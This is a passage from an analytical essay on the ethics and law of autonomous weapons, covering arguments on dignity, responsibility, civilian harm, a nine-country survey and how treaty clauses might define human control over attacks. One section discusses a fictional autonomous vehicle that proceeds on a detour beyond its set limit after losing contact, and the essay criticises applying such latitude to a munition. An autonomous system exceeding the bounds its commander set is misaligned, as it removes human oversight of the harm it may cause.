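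The reply also assumes that the soldier has the time and information to hold back. A rifleman who must meet a kill quota is capable of mercy but has little encouragement to show it. Anyone persuaded by Renic and Schwarz would have to regulate how the people in the system work, because adding a human to the procedure would not be enough.

### The people behind the machine

The philosopher Michael Robillard argues that human will lies behind every autonomous weapon. His *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) summarises the case he makes in a journal article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He is answering Robert Sparrow's argument that these weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the deaths. Sparrow reasons that nobody can justly blame the programmers or the commanders for what the weapon does, and that blaming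 a machine makes no sense.

Robillard replies with a dilemma. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it could respond to moral reasons and we could hold it responsible. We might also wrong it by reprogramming it or sending it to fight our wars. If the weapon is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, according to what they knew or should have known and how far they could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable malfunction. Robillard thinks it makes no difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures.

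Others agree with Robillard about the human role. According to Renic and Schwarz, Kevin Jon Heller says autonomous weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them", and Deane Baker says they reflect the intent of those who employ them. Thompson Chengeta counters that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions have delegated the legal and ethical judgements to it. Renic and Schwarz add that engineers train many of these systems instead of writing every rule, and that frequent updates make the weapons hard to verify. A commander may therefore be unable to foresee much of what her weapon will do. But Robillard can reply that she is to blame for using a weapon she could not predict.

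A reader who commented on Robillard's post raised a more practical problem. Even if responsibility always exists in principle, the line of contributors may be so long that nobody can work out who bears how much of it. Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, instead expects responsibility to collect at the top. He notes that the United States openly claims drone strikes in countries with which it is not at war. The people who can be blamed are too senior for any foreign court to reach, which creates an "accountability gap" rather than a responsibility gap. He adds that debate shifts from how soldiers carried out a particular mission to whether the war on terror is justified. A family that asks why their son died would then hear a defence of the war, which does not answer their question.

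Robillard's dilemma counts against the editorial's claim that societies relinquish responsibility, since somebody will usually be to blame, but it does not show that anyone willed the specific strike. Robillard concedes that the weapon's output may diverge from the intentions of the individuals who built and used it, and attributes this to the blind spots of any collective effort. The comparison with the office building can also support the editorial's case. If clerks stamped death warrants by formula and nobody ever read a file, most people would be appalled, even though the clerks were human.

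A landlord who ignores a faulty boiler is responsible for his tenant's death, but he had no reason for killing her. With weapons the killing is intended, and only the choice of victim may lack a reason. Artillery crews and soldiers who lay mines have killed people in this way for generations.

### One death, four weapons

If the argument from meaning condemns autonomous weapons because nobody chose the victim, it seems to condemn mines and unobserved artillery as well. Dumouchel compares mines with the British Brimstone missile, which checks what it finds against a stored signature, and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that waits in the air for radar emitters to attack. Someone who lays a mine knows nothing about the target's identity, while users of Brimstone and Harpy know roughly what they will hit. By that measure the mine is the more meaningless weapon, although it is much older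 and simpler.

Suppose a soldier dies while repairing an air-defence radar, and any of four weapons could have killed him. Assume the law permits all four attacks, so the only question is whether they differ in meaning.

| What killed him | Best answer to "why him?" | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| A sniper's bullet | "He was repairing the radar, and I wanted it out of action." | The sniper, who decided it before she fired |
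| Shelling of a map square | "We had a report of a radar in that square, and he was there." | The officer who ordered the fire, though her reason was about the place |
| A mine | "He stepped on it." | Anyone who finds the crater; the engineer can say only why she mined the track |
| A loitering munition | "His radar's signal matched the target profile." | An analyst with the weapon's records; the commander can say only why she wanted radars in that area destroyed |

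Only the sniper had a reason that was about the man she shot. Even her reason was not very personal, because she didn't know his name and would have shot anyone holding the spanner. Acheson and Moyes therefore can't demand that killers know their victims without condemning nearly all combat. But before she fired, the sniper did have a reason based on what this man was doing.

The loitering munition does surprisingly well on explanatory meaning. Its records connect the man's death with the working radar beside him, whereas the shell and the mine would just as readily have killed a shepherd on the same spot. If explanatory meaning were all that mattered, an army should prefer the munition to the shell, and keeping better records would make the munition better still. But an analyst assembled that explanation afterwards, and nobody had it in mind as a reason for killing him. Expressive meaning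 does not count against the munition either. The dead man's comrades would learn from any of the four that repairing radars is dangerous, and they would probably learn it most clearly from the munition, because they would discover that switching a radar on draws fire.

The moral differences are clearer if the man was a civilian working on a weather radar whose signal happened to fit the profile. The sniper might have noticed the airfield or his clothes and held her fire. If she shot him anyway, an inquiry could ask what she saw and why she took him for a soldier. If the munition killed him, nobody would have made any judgment about who he was, but an inquiry could still ask the commander why she launched it over an area with a civilian airfield, and might find her negligent. The officer who shelled the map square would face much the same question about her report.

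The main difference between the officer and the commander is time. The officer's report might have been ten minutes old when the shells landed, while a munition that loiters for hours may strike after everything the commander knew about the area has changed. The mine is the extreme case, because by the time someone steps on it, the engineer may have left the army and the front may have moved fifty kilometres.

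A defender of the argument can therefore accept part of the objection. He can condemn mines that lie in the ground for years, and shells that gunners fire into a map square without knowing what is there. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because the mines go on maiming civilians after wars end, so the bans are not evidence for the argument from meaning. He can also defend shelling based on a recent report, because the officer had a reason to strike that place at that time. But then he has to accept an autonomous munition that a commander sends against a known radar, over ground she has just checked, so a weapon's autonomy no longer settles whether the killing is acceptable.

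### The reading that survives

One version of the argument, about moral significance, survives these objections. It holds that an attack that kills people should be based on a responsible person's reason for striking that place at that time, and that this person should know enough about the attack for others to judge her decision. This is a minimum standard, so a murderer full of hatred can meet it and still deserve condemnation. "Meaningless" is a misleading name for violence that falls short of it, because a victim's family may understand the message perfectly and receive a long technical explanation, yet be unable to find anyone who had a reason for that attack.

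The argument can support a prohibition only if its proponents show that people under fire are owed such a reason. Acheson and Moyes more or less assume this when they say that machines would process people as objects, so the argument depends on a claim about respect.

The argument would then have to show that requiring a human reason for an attack justifies the deaths this might cause. Renic and Schwarz cite research by Larry Lewis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. In those cases somebody had a reason to attack, but the reason was false. If machines could avoid most of these mistakes, a government that insisted on human reasons would be accepting additional deaths, and it would owe those victims' families an explanation too.

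Finally, justifying a ban on the weapons, rather than a rule about attacks, requires evidence that commanders could not use them with such a reason, or would not in practice. That claim is plausible for a machine that roams a province for weeks. It is false for a radar-seeking munition used over a few square kilometres of checked ground, unless commanders under pressure would soon send the same munition over larger areas for longer periods. Acheson and Moyes offer no evidence that commanders would do this.

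## Other moral reasons for human control and what each requires

The objections defeat all of the argument from meaning except its claim that people under fire are owed a responsible person's reason for the attack. Other writers think these people are owed something else, such as a considered decision, a chance of mercy or somebody to blame. A drafter has to choose among these reasons for human control because they require different people to decide, at different times and with different knowledge.

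Suppose a commander wants to stop ammunition reaching the front. She sends a loitering munition to search twenty kilometres of road for up to six hours and strike the first vehicle that matches its target profile for a military lorry. It hits an army lorry and kills the driver, a soldier. The attack was lawful and no civilian was hurt, so any moral objection to killing him this way must rest on something other than the weapon's accuracy.

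### A considered decision before each killing

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued in 2012 that nobody may give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. In his view, a person must make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake before each use of force.

Asaro argues partly by analogy with courts. He understands due process as a right to have people question the rules and ask whether they fit the case. A program that only applies the rules cannot do this. He thinks the law of war needs the same kind of interpretation. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. To decide whether a man with a rifle is doing so, a soldier must judge what harm the man is likely to cause, how directly, and whether he is acting for one side in the war or guarding his goats.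 In Asaro's view, software that classified every such man correctly would still not have made the judgement the law requires.

He also requires the human to have training, adequate information and time to deliberate, and to be accountable for the result. He thinks someone who confirms a stream of targets on a screen, spending a few seconds on each, is little better than an automaton. A clause based on his argument would therefore forbid having an operator press a button when a light comes on, as well as the munition that killed the lorry driver.

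The analogy is weak because war is very different from a trial. The law allows soldiers to kill the driver because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and nobody has to hear his side or consider him individually. An officer who shells a trench makes one decision about a place and kills men she has never thought about. If Asaro's principle requires a decision about each person who dies, it rules out most artillery. If it requires only a decision about each attack, the commander can say that she considered the lives of the drivers on that road before she launched the weapon.

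Asaro's best reply would be that the commander considered them as things stood at launch, and five hours later the lorry might have been carrying wounded men. This is a good reason to limit the munition's search time and area, but a commander who stays within tight limits could still satisfy the principle without ever seeing the lorry.

### Dignity and its sceptics

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2016, argued that death by algorithm violates human dignity. A person facing a soldier can appeal to the soldier's humanity and hope to be spared. This is impossible with an autonomous weapon, which identifies a person only as a member of a category. On this view, the driver was wronged even though he was a lawful target, because nobody was in a position to spare him when the weapon struck.

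But the driver would have had no such chance against an artillery shell or a high-altitude bomber either, and it makes little difference to people being bombed whether the plane has a pilot. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity more than comparable weapons with a human crew, and he is wary of stretching the concept of dignity to cover whatever people find repugnant.

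Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, has advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. People use the word to mean many different things, and several objections based on dignity apply equally to older weapons. She thinks arguments about humanitarian law and human control are at least as strong.

The sceptics are right about long-range weapons, but their comparison is weaker at close range. A robot sentry at a checkpoint replaces a soldier who might have noticed that the figure running towards him was a frightened boy, so it takes away a chance of mercy that the victim would otherwise have had. The dignity argument therefore supports a ban on weapons that target people, particularly at close range, more strongly than it supports a ban on munitions that target lorries.

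### Respect for the enemy

In a 2016 essay on robots and respect, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what would still be wrong with a weapon that never hit an unlawful target. He started from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which holds that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, must address them as persons. Killing a soldier can meet this standard if the killer acknowledges what makes the soldier a legitimate target. Sparrow thinks that when a machine selects the soldier, there is "no one who decides whether the target of the attack should live or ...".

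Sparrow saw that this argument would also count against cruise missiles. If the autonomous weapon is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the driver and the commander who launched the weapon. The commander didn't know whom she would kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore relies on social convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on how people at the time understand the act. Sparrow believes most people already regard sending a robot to kill as expressing similar contempt. He admits this makes the case weaker than many critics would like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

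Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, find this argument unconvincing as it stands. Other weapons that people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, and autonomous weapons need not. They also read Nagel as concerned mainly with why the victim becomes a target. The victim is treated with respect if the attack responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and a machine that attacks only soldiers might meet that standard better than a gunner who shells everyone in an area. Sparrow's argument then depends on whether the convention he describes exists, which surveys could help establish.

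### Right reasons and equal combatants

Since Augustine, Christian writers on just war have cared about the state of a soldier's will when he kills. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew on this tradition to argue that autonomous weapons are objectionable because they cannot act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason probably requires beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness, which machines lack.

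Two of the three, writing later with Michael Skerker, acknowledge that the point "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot kill for good reasons also cannot kill out of hatred. If most soldiers had evil motives, a concern with motives would be grounds for replacing them with machines. The commander who sent the munition also had a good reason for wanting the lorries stopped, so the argument must require a good reason at the point where a particular lorry is selected.

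Skerker and colleagues think they have found what lies beneath these objections. Their argument begins with the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill and the same liability to be killed. It goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone normally has a right not to be killed.
2. Soldiers on each side have a duty to protect their own people, and no international authority can settle which side's war is just. We can therefore model them as giving up that right to one another, within the rules of war.
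3. Giving up the right creates a permission for the enemy, and only someone capable of having duties can hold a permission.
4. That capacity includes appreciating the value of human life, which a machine with no projects of its own and no sense of its mortality cannot do.
5. An officer cannot pass her permission on to something that could not have received it. A client who lets her accountant see her papers has not agreed to his sending them to another firm.

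An officer who leaves the killing to such a machine therefore wrongs her targets, even if they are all enemy soldiers. The same argument would apply if she sent trained dogs or an army of children.

A referee posed a dilemma for the authors. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is a mere tool and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their rights to it after all. The authors deny that a weapon must be a moral agent to follow the rules. Soldiers break the rules through bad moral judgement, but also through empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical ones, such as reacting too slowly. A machine might make so few empirical and practical mistakes that it followed the rules better than people do, without being a moral agent.

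They accept the first half, however, and this matters a great deal to anyone drafting a restriction. A munition that matches lorries against a stored profile is presumably a simple weapon, and if so, the argument gives no reason to object to how the driver died. Nor would it cover sensor-fused rounds and mines. A clause based on the argument would restrict only sophisticated machines, possibly including those best at sparing civilians, and someone would have to define where sophistication begins.

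The foundation of the argument is also disputed, because many philosophers deny that soldiers fighting an unjust war have the same permission to kill as their opponents. The argument is intended to explain why people recoil from these weapons, and is not expected to convert critics of the doctrine of equal permission. It does not cover the more complicated case of conscripts, who are many of the dead in large wars.

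The argument requires only that the human be able to grasp the weight of what he is doing, whether or not he uses that ability. A missile officer on a submarine qualifies, although he never sees his victims. A callous officer who selects targets in a hurry would also satisfy Skerker and his colleagues, but not Asaro.

### Someone to answer for the death

In 2007 Sparrow had made a different argument, about the responsibility gap. As Skerker and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument starts from the premise that we may wage war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause. Sparrow thinks nobody could justly bear responsibility for what a highly sophisticated autonomous weapon does, so on this argument using one would treat the enemy like vermin.

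Purves and Jenkins have questioned why the gap would matter if the weapon never made a mistake, since it would then be odd to object that nobody would be to blame for its mistakes. Robillard denies that there is a gap. Seumas Miller (2025) argues similarly but explains more fully how several people can be responsible for one death.

In his example of a drone strike, a soldier sees a man digging beside a road and suspects that he is planting a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts conclude that the soldier was right, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Nobody carried out the whole strike alone, but each of them acted on the understanding that together they would kill the man only if he was planting a bomb. Each is therefore responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death.

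Miller argues that the same applies when software does part of the work. Commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm it causes, and designers and manufacturers who knew may share that responsibility. Where existing roles leave nobody with a clear duty, the gap is an institutional fault that armed forces can repair by redesigning the roles.

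This does not lead him to accept every weapon. He would prohibit those that nobody can override once they are activated, the only ones that count as autonomous in his narrower use of the word. He would require human approval of each attack wherever a weapon that works that way is fit for the task. Otherwise he thinks a weapon with an override may be acceptable, depending on what is at stake, in three situations:

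- The people supervising have the time and information to judge each target and stop the weapon.
- So many attackers arrive at once, for instance in a large formation of aircraft, that the supervisors can only decide whether to begin or halt the whole response.
- A single attacker threatens a massive loss of civilian life, other civilians are close by, and nobody has time to make a reasoned decision about the override.

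In the last situation, nobody can use the override sensibly. Miller calls this an acute dilemma and holds the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon responsible. His reply to Sparrow is persuasive, but it also shows that someone can be responsible for a strike without controlling it. The commander in the lorry example can be entirely responsible for the driver's death simply because she launched the munition, whether or not she approved the strike.

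Joint responsibility may also be hard to enforce when dozens of people each contributed a little. Miller suggests making the military unit itself criminally liable and punishing commanders more heavily than subordinates. A drafter who cares most about responsibility should therefore focus on testing, record-keeping, named roles and penalties, because requiring human approval would do little by itself to hold anyone accountable for a mistake.

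### If machines killed fewer civilians

The objection that human control might lead to more deaths applies to all these arguments, as it did to the argument from meaning. Suppose that in some kind of fighting, human troops kill three civilians for every ten enemy combatants, and machines would kill two. A treaty requiring human troops would then lead to one more civilian death for every ten combatants killed. Those civilians have dignity too, and their families may not think it respectful to let them die so that combatants are killed by people capable of moral reasoning.

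Arkin, the best-known advocate of this view, argues not only from a robot's lack of emotion but also from its ability to hold its fire and risk destruction while it makes sure of a target, and to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Skerker and colleagues are developing an objection to these weapons, but they also see good reason to think that machines could make drastically fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Lewis's finding about misidentification in Afghanistan suggests how large the gain might be.

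The evidence that people do badly is solid, but the claim that machines would do better in real combat is still a forecast. Miller cites a 2021 UN report that a Turkish-made drone attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without human intervention, but we cannot infer from one reported attack how many civilians soldiers would have killed in the drone's place. The sceptics' evidence is also dated. When Asaro and Sparrow wrote, software struggled to pick out objects in cluttered scenes, and it has improved a great deal since. It may be harder for software to recognise when a warship can no longer fight because its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, as the ship's radar image might look the same as before.

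Sparrow accepted that machines could already reliably distinguish military from civilian objects in some settings, mostly ones with few civilians, such as air combat, anti-submarine warfare and attacks on artillery. The accuracy of autonomous weapons is least certain in crowded cities, where it would save the most civilian lives.

Sparrow also objects on moral grounds, arguing that an army which negligently kills two civilians cannot excuse itself by pointing to another that kills three, because we owe the innocent perfect compliance. That is right about negligence, but a commander who picks the weapon likely to kill the fewest civilians is not negligent, and the rule of precautions may even require her choice.

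Asaro's better answer is that if software can tell civilians from fighters more reliably than soldiers can, an army can use it to advise the soldiers. Suppose a soldier would wrongly fire on 10 of every 100 civilians he encounters, and the software on 5. If the weapon fires only when both judge the person to be a fighter, and their mistakes are unrelated, it will fire on one civilian in 200, compared with one in 20 for the software alone. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because poor light can cause both to err and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. But if the soldier can only veto the software's targets, his veto will not make the weapon fire on more civilians than the software would alone.

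The veto takes time and needs a working communications link, and the soldier will sometimes spare a fighter who goes on to kill someone. Arkin's case is therefore strongest where a person cannot respond quickly enough, as when a salvo of missiles is approaching a town, or where jamming has cut the link. It gives much less reason to remove the human from a slow hunt for lorries when the video feed is working.

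The benefit of accuracy also depends on the instructions people give. Miller writes that Israel seems to have used AI targeting systems in Gaza under a very permissive reading of proportionality, which put tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target. A perfectly accurate machine following that policy would still put those civilians at risk. And if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths from three to two for every ten combatants killed, but made force so easy to use that the amount of fighting doubled, more civilians would die overall.

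None of this refutes the argument that autonomous weapons could save civilian lives. Skerker and colleagues deliberately leave open whether principled objections outweigh better results. Anyone who relies on dignity or respect should be prepared to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold that principle. A large, well-documented advantage for machines in sparing civilians would be very hard to dismiss.

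### What people in nine countries think

Sparrow's appeal to convention makes public opinion relevant in a way that it is not for most of the other arguments. The best recent evidence is in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand.

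Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three involved lethal force. The last of these was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". It received the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

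The same people were asked how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The averages for five of the countries look hard to reconcile:

| Country | AI identifies targets for future air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
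|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

Respondents in all five countries agree overwhelmingly with the principle, and to almost the same degree. Yet in four of the countries, the average respondent rates a weapon that seems to violate it as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate. Perhaps people endorse the principle without applying it to particular weapons, or perhaps the word "defence" reassured them. They may also have pictured tanks when they read "enemy units". Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

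The belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for the six uses together. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had practically no association with support for the six uses as a group, though it predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system. Unexpectedly, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses.

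Roughly a third of the French sample and a quarter of the British had no opinion and did not rate the autonomous system. The survey also did not cover Russia, Israel, India, or places at war such as Ukraine.

These figures do very little to settle most of the moral arguments. Whether killing by machine violates dignity, for example, doesn't depend on French public opinion. Sparrow's argument does depend on what people think, because it appeals to a convention, and a convention exists only if people share it. The near-unanimous support for human control over life and death is some evidence that they do. The lukewarm acceptance of an actual autonomous weapon is evidence that the convention is vague, or that people allow exceptions for defence.

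Disapproval of autonomous weapons is also not enough to establish a convention that using them is disrespectful. People who reject the weapons because they expect them to malfunction are worried about safety, and better engineering might change their minds. To support Sparrow, a survey would have to ask whether respondents would still object to a machine that never made a mistake, and whether they would regard its use as an insult to the enemy. It would also need to include people likely to face such weapons, since soldiers and civilians in a war zone may have a different idea of what shows contempt for them. Skerker and colleagues similarly warn against treating survey results as decisive without examining them critically.

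Sparrow's argument relies on a convention, and conventions can change. The argument will weaken if people become used to autonomous weapons, while a treaty adopted soon might strengthen the convention. Campaigners can reasonably use this as a reason to act quickly, but a convention that can change is an awkward basis for claiming that the weapons are evil in themselves.

### What each reason would put in a clause

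Nearly all these reasons permit a weapon that shoots down missiles over empty sea. They lead to different conclusions about the lorry, because its target profile describes an object but the driver dies. A clause that is lenient towards weapons aimed at objects must therefore specify whether an occupied vehicle counts as an object. Few of these authors had treaty language in mind, so several of the requirements in the table are inferences from their arguments.

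| Reason | Who must decide | What they must know | When they must decide | Are weapons aimed at objects alone acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The person who orders the attack | Why this place is worth striking now, and who is likely to be there | Shortly before the strike | Yes, where they are unlikely to hit people |
| Considered decision | A trained, accountable person with time to think | Who may die, and what makes killing them lawful | Before each use of force | Yes, if no lives are at stake |
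| Dignity | Someone able to show mercy | Whether the person is surrendering, wounded or harmless | Up to the moment of firing | Yes, if nobody is inside |
| Respect for the enemy | A person, for as long as convention condemns selection by machine | What makes the target legitimate | When selecting the target | Yes, if nobody is inside; otherwise it depends on the convention |
| Right reasons | The person who selects the target | The facts that justify the attack, which must also be her motive | When selecting the target | Yes, if nobody is inside |
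| Moral equality of combatants | Any combatant capable of moral judgement | That the targets are enemy combatants whose lives matter as much as her own | When selecting the target | Yes, if nobody is inside; simple weapons may also attack crewed vehicles |
| Responsibility | Commanders, analysts and operators with defined roles | How the weapon behaves and where it may fail | At deployment, and again during the attack if there is time to override | Yes, if someone answers for the damage |
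| Fewer civilian deaths | Whichever combination of people and machines makes the fewest mistakes | Error rates in comparable conditions | Whenever a human check would reduce harm | Yes, and so are sufficiently accurate weapons aimed at people |

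## Deciding what humans must control and how much

The commander who sent a munition after lorries shared control of the attack with other people. Engineers had decided which sensor readings would count as an army lorry, officials had bought the munition, and a headquarters had decided to stop ammunition reaching the front. The commander chose the road and the hours, but nobody chose which lorry to attack. A government could point to any of these people and say that a human was in control, so a treaty clause has to specify what humans must control before it specifies how much control they need.

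### The case for the individual attack

One attack may include several strikes, and requiring human control over each strike would forbid some weapons that hardly anyone objects to. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries that defend ships, vehicles or bases with systems that automatically fire at incoming missiles and rockets. An operator sets the rules for such a system, switches it on and can switch it off, but does not press a button for each rocket.

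Article 36 asks for control over the attack instead. In 2016 Article 36 derived this demand from Additional Protocol I, roughly as follows:

1. IHL binds people. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is not applying the law, and the commander has to allow for its behaviour when she decides whether an attack is lawful.
2. She must direct each attack at a specific military objective, and an object qualifies only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
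3. She must weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and somebody should be able to cancel or suspend the attack.
4. A person therefore has to make a legal judgement about this objective at this time, and needs enough control to act on it.
5. It follows that a machine may not set its own objective, or move from one attack to the next, without a new human judgement.

The argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, so better software would not refute it. Article 36 also denies that engineers could build the judgement into the machine beforehand, because the rules call for a decision in each case. The words "at this time" are hard to interpret. A commander who launches a munition at noon has judged the circumstances at noon, but the argument does not settle whether her judgement still covers a strike at 6 p.m.

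The group also had a reason not to move the judgement to a higher level. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level, where a unit fights over a village, from the operational level of a regional campaign and the strategic level of the whole war. If lawyers judged only the campaign, they could approve it for its expected overall result even if some of its attacks were unlawful. A month of strikes on a railway might bring a large advantage with little harm to civilians overall, and still include a strike on a crowded station.

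### How one attack could grow into a campaign

International humanitarian law does not limit how far apart the strikes in one attack may be or how long the attack may last. The organisation Article 36 thought it might be reasonable to treat strikes on a group of fighting vehicles as one attack if the commander knew the area and it had clear bounds. If the same vehicles were spread over more and more ground, the commander would at some point know too little about the area to make a legal judgement. Article 36 admitted that the law does not identify that point.

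Autonomous weapons give armies a reason to define an attack more broadly. Suppose a general orders forty munitions to destroy the enemy's artillery anywhere in a province within a week. If people had to find and approve each target, the week would contain dozens of attacks, each with its own human judgement. Because the munitions find the guns themselves, the general's lawyers may call the whole week one attack. He would then satisfy a rule that requires human judgement for every attack, even though his decision on Monday has to cover a strike on Saturday in a town the enemy entered on Friday.

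Article 36 expected this to also weaken weapons reviews, because a weapon that changes what counts as an attack changes the test it has to pass.

Roff and Moyes wanted the requirement for human control to keep the concept of an attack from expanding. They argued that orders from the operational or strategic level cannot count as control over an attack, so the general's Monday decision would not qualify. But requiring control over each attack does not by itself stop an army from widening what it counts as one attack. Control would also have to require something the general cannot have for a whole province, such as current knowledge of who is near the guns. A drafter can limit the area and duration of an attack directly, or specify what somebody must know about it. Doing both is safer, because lawyers can stretch a phrase like "adequate information" as easily as they can stretch "attack".

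### Control spread over the targeting process

It may be hard to tell who controls an ordinary air strike. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot sent to strike a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already chosen and approved. Everything the pilot knows about the target before releasing the weapon comes from sensors and computers. The pilot is responsible for carrying out the mission but did not identify or select the target.

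Cases like this led the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof to look for control in the work of the whole organisation. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she argues that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces choose and attack targets in practice. Focusing on the last person to touch the weapon misses most of the decisions that led to the strike. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

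Some writers have drawn permissive conclusions from the same practice. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) thinks that in many situations forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input. He requires that the state follow steps like those in NATO's doctrine, and that people still decide when and how to use the weapon under the current conditions. The Dutch government has gone further, holding that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan the operation.

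Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, answer that the Dutch approach suits only targets that planners know about in advance, such as a bridge marked on a map. It suits dynamic targeting, in which targets turn up during the mission, much less well. A munition that loiters in search of lorries does only dynamic targeting. If the commander's role ends with the plan, she still has a legal duty to spare civilians but can't carry it out when a school bus appears.

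Ekelhof's evidence is a good reason not to demand that one person know everything, but a weaker reason to make the process itself what humans must control. Article 36 accepted that many people and machines may gather the information, but wanted it brought together at some point so that somebody could make an informed judgement. A clause can let the work spread across a whole headquarters while requiring that, for each attack, an identifiable person receives the results and decides.

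### Control over the weapon's whole life

Some of the most important decisions come years before any attack. Roff and Moyes described three layers of control. Designers, buyers and trainers exercise it before the fighting, commanders during it, and courts and disciplinary bodies after it. Designers have to say where a weapon will behave predictably, because a profile that works in open desert may fail in a town. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* similarly calls on experts to trace the human judgement embedded in a weapon through its life cycle.

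By 2024 Roff was mainly emphasizing this wider structure. In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she takes control to mean processes and rules. She imagines a combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses the threats there, picks a munition, fires it and flies home. She thinks the aircraft could meet the standard of meaningful human control, depending on the rules that govern its use. In her view, the real dispute is about which tasks a commander may delegate. She also warns that people who insist that a human pull the trigger could end up preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate system.

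Her warning is sound, but every army has processes and rules. If having them were enough, all of its weapons would count as under control, and Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude that loose reading. Her view is compatible with the 2016 paper only if one of the rules requires a human to judge each attack.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving up the word "control". They start from mission command, a practice in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk and leaves them to work out how. A machine would likewise receive the commander's intent and act on its own within it. It could also divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines. Their reasons are practical. An enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on, constant oversight slows decisions down, and an army gains little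 from an autonomous system if it never lets the system act on its own.

Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional worked example in which an uncrewed vehicle, which itself attacks nobody, is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it sets off on the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as evidence of the machine's competence.

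Hepworth and colleagues' position is easier to accept when the aim is to save a life than when it is to attack. Suppose a munition finds no lorry in its search area, loses contact and extends the search by 7% because the commander plainly wanted lorries stopped. She has never considered the civilians in the extra strip of land, and approving the strike afterwards will not help them. Human subordinates also exceed their orders, but they answer for it afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which mission command relies does not apply to machines. For attacks, a fixed boundary and an instruction to stop searching when the link fails would deal with jamming at less risk.

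An earlier version of the idea is easier to reconcile with a treaty. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and modelled it on the directives that patients write about their future medical care. People would set out beforehand which well-bounded actions a system may take in each of a range of scenarios. If the scenarios are specific enough, that is still a human decision about particular circumstances.

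Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, extends the demand for control beyond the armed forces to democratic control. A commander might properly control every attack in a war that her country's voters know little about, using weapons that officials bought in secret. A treaty clause about attacks would not solve this. But a treaty could still give citizens and parliaments information they could use, for example by requiring governments to publish their weapons reviews and the civilian objects that a target profile may match.

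The main rule is best applied to the attack, because commanders already have to make legal judgements at that level and because an attack can involve anything from a mortar to a swarm. Duties to test weapons, train operators and keep records can support that rule without replacing it. A drafter who accepts the argument from dignity will want a stricter rule for weapons that target people, since mercy is possible only at the level of the single strike.

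### What Article 36's four elements add

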